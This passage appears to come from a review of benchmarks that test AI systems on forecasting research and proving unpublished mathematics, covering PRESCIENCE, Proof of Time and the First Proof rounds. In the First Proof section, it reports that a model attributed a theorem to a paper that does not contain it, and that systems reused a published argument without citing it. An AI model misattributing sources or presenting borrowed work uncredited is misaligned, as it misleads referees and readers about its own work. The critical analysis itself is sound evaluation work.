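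*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger test limited to AI research. The dataset contains about 98,000 papers from October 2023 to September 2025, and the test papers start in October 2024. In one of seven tasks, a model is given the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that most influenced a test paper, and has to write that paper's title and abstract. A model judge scores their similarity to the originals from 1 to 10.

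| What the judge compared with the real paper | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random | 4.31 |
| Abstract by GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Abstract by GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| Abstract by a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

On average, GPT-5 scored only 1.3 points more than a program would by returning one of the papers it was given, but some predictions closely matched the actual research. For a paper on detecting when a language model lacks the information to answer a question, the agent proposed looking for a direction in the model's internal activity that indicates this. The researchers had used the same idea, and the judge gave the match 9 out of 10.

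The list of influential papers is a large hint, because the authors chose those papers after they had the idea. In another task, the system knows only who the authors are and has to pick the earlier papers that will influence their next one. If a paper has three such influences, the score is the share of the system's top three suggestions that are correct. The best systems averaged 6–7%. An agent that works from the whole literature has to find the influential papers itself, so the similarity scores probably overstate how well it would anticipate particular papers.

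Broad trends were also hard to predict. Ajith and colleagues used simple rules to predict how each of 202 topics' share of papers would change from one year to the next. The best rule, based on the citation records of each topic's authors, explained 17% of the variation. Extending the past trend in a straight line explained 15%. They did not test language models on this task, so these results are a baseline for an agent to beat.

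### A year of simulated research

Ajith and colleagues then combined their systems to simulate a year of AI research from 1 October 2024. For each day, the simulation sampled the number of papers and the size of each team, predicted who would work together and picked the earlier papers they would build on. GPT-5 wrote the titles and abstracts, and the simulation added them to the literature available on later days. The researchers ran the simulation six times. To measure diversity, they sampled 100 papers from each month and compared each with the ten most similar papers from that month.

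The simulated papers were consistently less diverse than the real ones. They also became less novel over the year when compared with the growing literature, which included the simulation's own output. This decline largely disappeared when they were compared only with papers from before October 2024, so GPT-5 was repeating itself more than it was drifting back towards old research. The simulated teams and their chosen sources were more varied than the real ones, which suggests the narrowing happened when GPT-5 wrote the abstracts.

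The result applies to one model and one way of connecting the steps. Real researchers also run experiments, and an unexpected result can change what they study next, but the simulation couldn't give GPT-5 any unexpected results. The repetition still matters for anyone who scores an agent on hundreds of claims, because claims that share an idea are not independent evidence.

### Predicting citations and awards

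Some tests ask about outcomes that are easy to count, which avoids the need to match ideas to papers. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to predict which new papers in natural language processing would get the most citations, which would win awards, what professors would work on next and how well models would score on benchmarks. Agents could consult stored records from before a cutoff date but had no internet access. The test contains 1,122 questions, and the abstract's figure of more than 30,000 instances probably counts repeated runs by different models.

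These outcomes measure attention and reputation rather than truth. Mistaken papers can collect many citations while correct ones go unnoticed for years. The citation counts date from November 2025 and cover papers that appeared earlier that year, so they reflect early popularity. The models could also see the authors' names, so one could do well just by recognising famous researchers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are imperfect proxies for an idea's quality.

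Agents did better than models answering directly, by about ten percentage points on citations. On the questions about professors, accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds. That increase is weak evidence of the value of an agent's reasoning, because the models answering directly did not have the professors' earlier papers. A fairer comparison would include those papers in the prompts for the models answering directly.

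Awards were much harder to predict. Models had to assign each paper to one of four levels, from a secondary publication track to best paper. The highest score on 2025 papers was 33.6%, where random guessing gives 25%. This is weak evidence of skill, because it was the best result from eleven models and, with only 122 papers, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 42%. Some low scores may be due to the harness, since 29% of a sample of 1,759 agent runs across the test reached the step limit before giving an answer.

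### What a lead of 404 days means

Tao and colleagues had their system, Continuous Knowledge Metabolism, propose hypotheses on 50 topics in machine learning. It read papers in six two-month batches from 2024 and 2025, updated its notes after each batch and wrote roughly three hypotheses. A model judge then looked for matching papers from 2025 onwards. For 36 of the 50 topics, at least one hypothesis matched a paper, compared with 15 topics for a simpler system that received all the papers in one prompt.

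The 36 topics sound more impressive than the hit rate of 5.8%, but they follow from it. With 17.3 hypotheses per topic, independent hits at that rate would give at least one on

1 − (1 − 0.058)^17.3 ≈ 64%

of topics, close to the observed 72%. The advantage over the simpler system is better evidence, because the same judge scored both. Neither system faced random comparison claims, however, so the number of matches expected by chance is unknown.

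The average lead of 404 days, based on 55 hits, depends heavily on the dates that Tao and colleagues chose. Only papers from 2025 onwards counted, so any hit for a hypothesis from March 2024 had a lead of at least about nine months. The search ended in 2026, which ruled out long leads for hypotheses from late 2025. If the leads were spread evenly between the shortest (66 days) and the longest (757), the average would be about 411 days, almost the same as the reported figure.

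The lead may also be counted from too early a date. Tao and colleagues count it from the date of the batch, but the hypotheses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. They say the training data of all their models end in 2024 or earlier, though for this one they specify only a date before the second quarter of 2025. One hypothesis about understanding long videos is dated March 2024 and matched a paper from January 2025, a reported lead of 326 days. The model may have learned from most of the research published in between. The lead could be close to zero if counted from the end of the model's training data.

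The system did best where the field was already moving in one direction. Of the hypotheses prompted by several papers reaching similar conclusions, 3.8% matched later work, compared with 0.8% of those prompted by contradictory findings. Tao and colleagues point out that one more paper on the same idea adds the least when a field is converging. A more elaborate version scored higher for originality, but only 1.4% of its hypotheses matched later work. As Sourati and Evans found with their program, a test based on later papers can penalise unusual ideas, though this version's hypotheses may also have been worse.

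### Newer models and live questions

Almost all of these results come from replayed tests, which risk leakage. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Newer models may well choose routes better, since scores on that task rose from 53% for GPT-4o to 79% for GPT-5.4. Scores on the yes-or-no questions did not improve between those two models, and if the questions are the main problem, a stronger model may not score higher either.

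CUSP also includes a small live test called the Time Capsule. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any model had predicted. This fits the view that models underestimate the pace of progress, but the first questions to resolve are the ones where progress was fast, so early results are biased toward that view.

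Wu and colleagues used the Time Capsule to compare the models' expectations rather than score their accuracy. Some of its questions can now be answered, including what the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics would be for and how high the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, would be in October 2026. The models' forecasts for that score, without tools, ranged from 59% to 68%. Anyone can compare the forecasts with the actual results, which the models could not have seen beforehand.

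## Solved but unpublished mathematics: the three First Proof tests

Mathematicians often finish a proof months before they publish it, so they can supply questions whose answers are known but not yet public. In 2026 a group of them used such questions for First Proof, a sealed test of whether AI can prove research-level statements. They ran it three times and tightened the rules as they went.

| | February | June | October |
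|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages or less | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to | The organisers | The organisers |
| Human help during the run | Possible, and nobody checked | None | None |
| Grading | None | About 30 referees, one verdict per proof | About 30 referees, three scores per proof |
| A wrong proof, compared with no proof | Not graded | No worse | Worse |
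| Best result for one system | Not established | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

### February: ten questions and no grades

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They posted the encrypted answers online and released them about a week later, on 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any system. The organisers warned that this was not yet a benchmark, because it had too few questions and no grading scheme.

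OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct. It had also believed the proof of Problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

The model that produced those five proofs was still in training, and an early version solved two problems before later versions solved at least three more. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, they chose the attempt they judged best from a few. OpenAI disclosed all this and conceded that the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. The result shows what the model and its developers could do together in a week, but not how often the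 model would succeed alone.

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers also found some other solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases could not tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

### The safeguards added in June

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter procedure:

1. Collect unpublished proofs. Each contributor supplied a problem and a complete proof that had never appeared in public, and another expert checked the proof. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September.
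2. Screen the problems without exposing them. Contributors tried their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a 30-minute limit. Such a query hands the question to a company that may later enter the test. During the February screening, Google kept queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. In the second round, contributors used *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store the query.
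3. Preregister a description. Contributors wrote down what was new in their proof, how it worked and how difficult the problem was. Readers can use this to see whether an AI's proof contains the hard part.
4. Allow one attempt. The organisers ran each system on computers they controlled, gave it all ten problems and collected its answers within 24 hours. Nobody could send it a hint.
5. Hide the systems' names. Two or three referees graded each solution under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger.
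6. Fix the verdicts. A solution could be essentially flawless, need minor revisions, need major revisions or deserve rejection, and the first two counted as passes. A gap was minor if the referee would trust a specialist to repair it without checking the repair.
7. Publish everything, including the failed proofs, referee reports, code, logs and costs. A harness could call its models as often as it liked within the 24 hours, so readers need the costs to see how much work one attempt involved.

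The organisers admitted only systems built on publicly available models. According to a Chinese news report, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), this rule excluded Google's mathematics system Aletheia, and OpenAI was the only large company to enter. The other three entrants were harnesses from universities.

### Seventeen passes out of 39

| System | Main model | Passes | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
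| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed all seven. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that no other system passed.

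ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed, since GPT-5.5 Pro did. A preregistered rule for technical failures would have settled how to count the problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as six or seven and GPT-5.5 Pro's as four or five, because some answers were borderline.

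Expert referees were essential to checking the proofs. For Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro easily derived the result from a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's contributor. Guth's paper does not contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement to be proved. In Problem 5, the same model treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, an error that a non-expert would have struggled to find.

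A proof could pass without being ready to publish. Referees found only five of the 17 passing solutions essentially flawless. The rules put every correct and comprehensible proof at "minor revisions" or higher, however bad its writing or citations.

The time people needed to solve a problem, as recorded in the preregistered descriptions, was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 took its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, yet GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both gave essentially flawless proofs. Guth spent about two weeks on Problem 4, using a third of his working time, and no system came close to solving it. The contributors of Problem 7 found their answer within hours, and all four systems passed.

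The descriptions also show that a proof could pass without the contributors' main idea. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and its contributors considered their main idea to be a link with a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed the link but passed by settling other cases, some of them in a new way. Neither the human proof nor ProofCouncil's solves the problem completely.

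### Problem 2 and the paper Möbius band

A Möbius band is a loop with a half twist. In 2025, Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a paper strip can form a smooth Möbius band only if it is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Problem 2 asked for a proof of the same limit for bands made of flat triangles that may stretch and shrink in certain ways. The proof for Problem 2 was unpublished, but Schwartz's proof of the original result was public.

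Schwartz predicted in his preregistered description that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. All three systems that passed adapted his published argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line and reused its labels without citing it. The UCLA harness also reused the labels and left the paper out of its bibliography.

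*Nature* described the June round as the first formally graded test of research-level problems that were absent from the training data. The training data lacked the exact answer to Problem 2 but contained its central idea. As with Co-Scientist and the earlier paper on phage tails, the systems showed they could adapt a published argument, which is useful but much easier than inventing one. Excluding Problem 2, six of the remaining nine problems had a passing solution.

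The organisers had wanted the screening to exclude problems with a closely related published proof, but it could show only that some models failed to use such a proof within 30 minutes. A contributor's description of the closest published work is a better safeguard, because referees can then judge what a solution adds to that work. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubted that the unsolved problems were harder than the others, but thought they were further from the published literature.

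### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

In the June round a system had nothing to lose by submitting a bad proof, and referees had to read 19 that they rejected. For the third round the organisers scored correctness from −1 to 1. Incorrect proofs could get a negative score, while a blank answer or an openly partial one got 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that has a probability *p* of being right can expect

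*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only if *p* is above 50%, so the best strategy for a high score is otherwise to leave the problem blank. The referees scored exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports how many problems each system solved, counting a problem as solved if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. The last column adds the range of success rates compatible with each result.

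| System | Main model | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 of 10 | 55–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

Siege left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. Blanks and wrong proofs both count as unsolved in the headline count, so Siege gets no credit there for leaving problems blank. The average correctness score is a better measure for readers who care about referees' time.

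GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. ProofCouncil solved at least two problems that Astra did not. If they differed on only those two, and each system was equally likely to win either one, ProofCouncil would win both by chance one time in four. ProofCouncil's harness may well help, but ten problems are too few to establish that. MerLean also used Astra and solved fewer problems than Astra alone, so a more elaborate system does not necessarily solve more problems.

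Citations improved but remained weak. According to First Proof's press release (2026), referees found the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition.

Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If it had been as capable as Astra, a split as lopsided as zero to seven would have occurred about three times in a thousand, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are far behind, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one entrant, whose harness may partly explain its result. The organisers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027.

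### How far the scores carry

The intervals in the table account only for chance in the selection of problems, and the organisers did not select the problems at random. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of candidate questions in the June round at about 20. After screening questions with AI models, the organisers dropped two because the models had led them to published results that answered or nearly answered the questions. None of the screening models solved any of the ten problems chosen. GPT-5.5 Pro was not among those models, because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention, but the closely related GPT-5.5 was. GPT-5.5 Pro would therefore probably have scored higher on unscreened problems of the same kind.

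Other choices made the test easier than research in general. Somebody had already found a proof of limited length for every problem. On open Erdős problems, where nobody knew whether a short proof existed, Adamczewski and Bloom found that GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, though it also had to write its proofs in Lean.

For the third round, neither the press release nor First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) mentions screening with AI models, only refereeing of the human proofs. If the organisers dropped the screening, OpenAI's score may have risen from five to seven partly because the problems were easier, although the longer proofs would have made them harder. Even if the problems were equally difficult, a model with a constant 60% success rate would solve at least two more problems in the second of two rounds about one time in four. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two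 rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Measuring a 70% success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 problems. Collecting that many would take a lot of work, because a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable ones a year. The organisers could learn more from the same ten problems by asking specialists who haven't seen the answers to attempt them under the same time limit, and comparing their scores with the AI scores.

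First Proof also covers only the last stage of mathematical research, after someone else has chosen the question, defined the concepts and often stated the result. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving results, but had no concrete proposal for testing an AI's ability to find them.

### Running the same test in a laboratory science

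A biology version of the test would differ most in its questions. An agent told to "prove that the limit is √3" knows the result but still has all the work to do, whereas an agent told to "show that blocking enzyme E reduces scarring" already has the result a biologist would want it to predict. The biology question would have to be "What happens to the scarred area when enzyme E is blocked?", and the agent would answer with the direction and size of the change and a probability.

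Predictions of laboratory results can be right by luck, which is practically impossible for a complete proof. A coin toss gets at least seven out of ten yes-or-no questions right about one time in six. A laboratory version of the test would therefore need comparison claims and probably hundreds of questions. Grading would be faster, because judges can compare a predicted number with a measured one in minutes, but assessing the agent's explanations would still require specialists.

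The sealed answers would also be less certain than in mathematics. A referee can check a proof by reading it, but an experimental result may be a fluke, so a second laboratory should repeat at least a sample of the experiments before the test. Laboratories should submit every experiment they finished in a given period, including those that found no effect. Otherwise, an agent could score well by always predicting an effect.

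Experimental results would also be harder to keep secret than proofs, because an experiment may leave traces in grant applications, trial registries and conference abstracts. Each laboratory would have to list these traces and everyone who has seen the data, and delay its preprint until the agents have answered. CASP's organizers have persuaded structural biologists to do this for three decades, helped by an archive that already held back their results. Most other fields would first have to set up such an archive.

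Each laboratory could register its expected result, instead of a description of the proof, before it runs the experiment, so that testers can score unexpected results separately.
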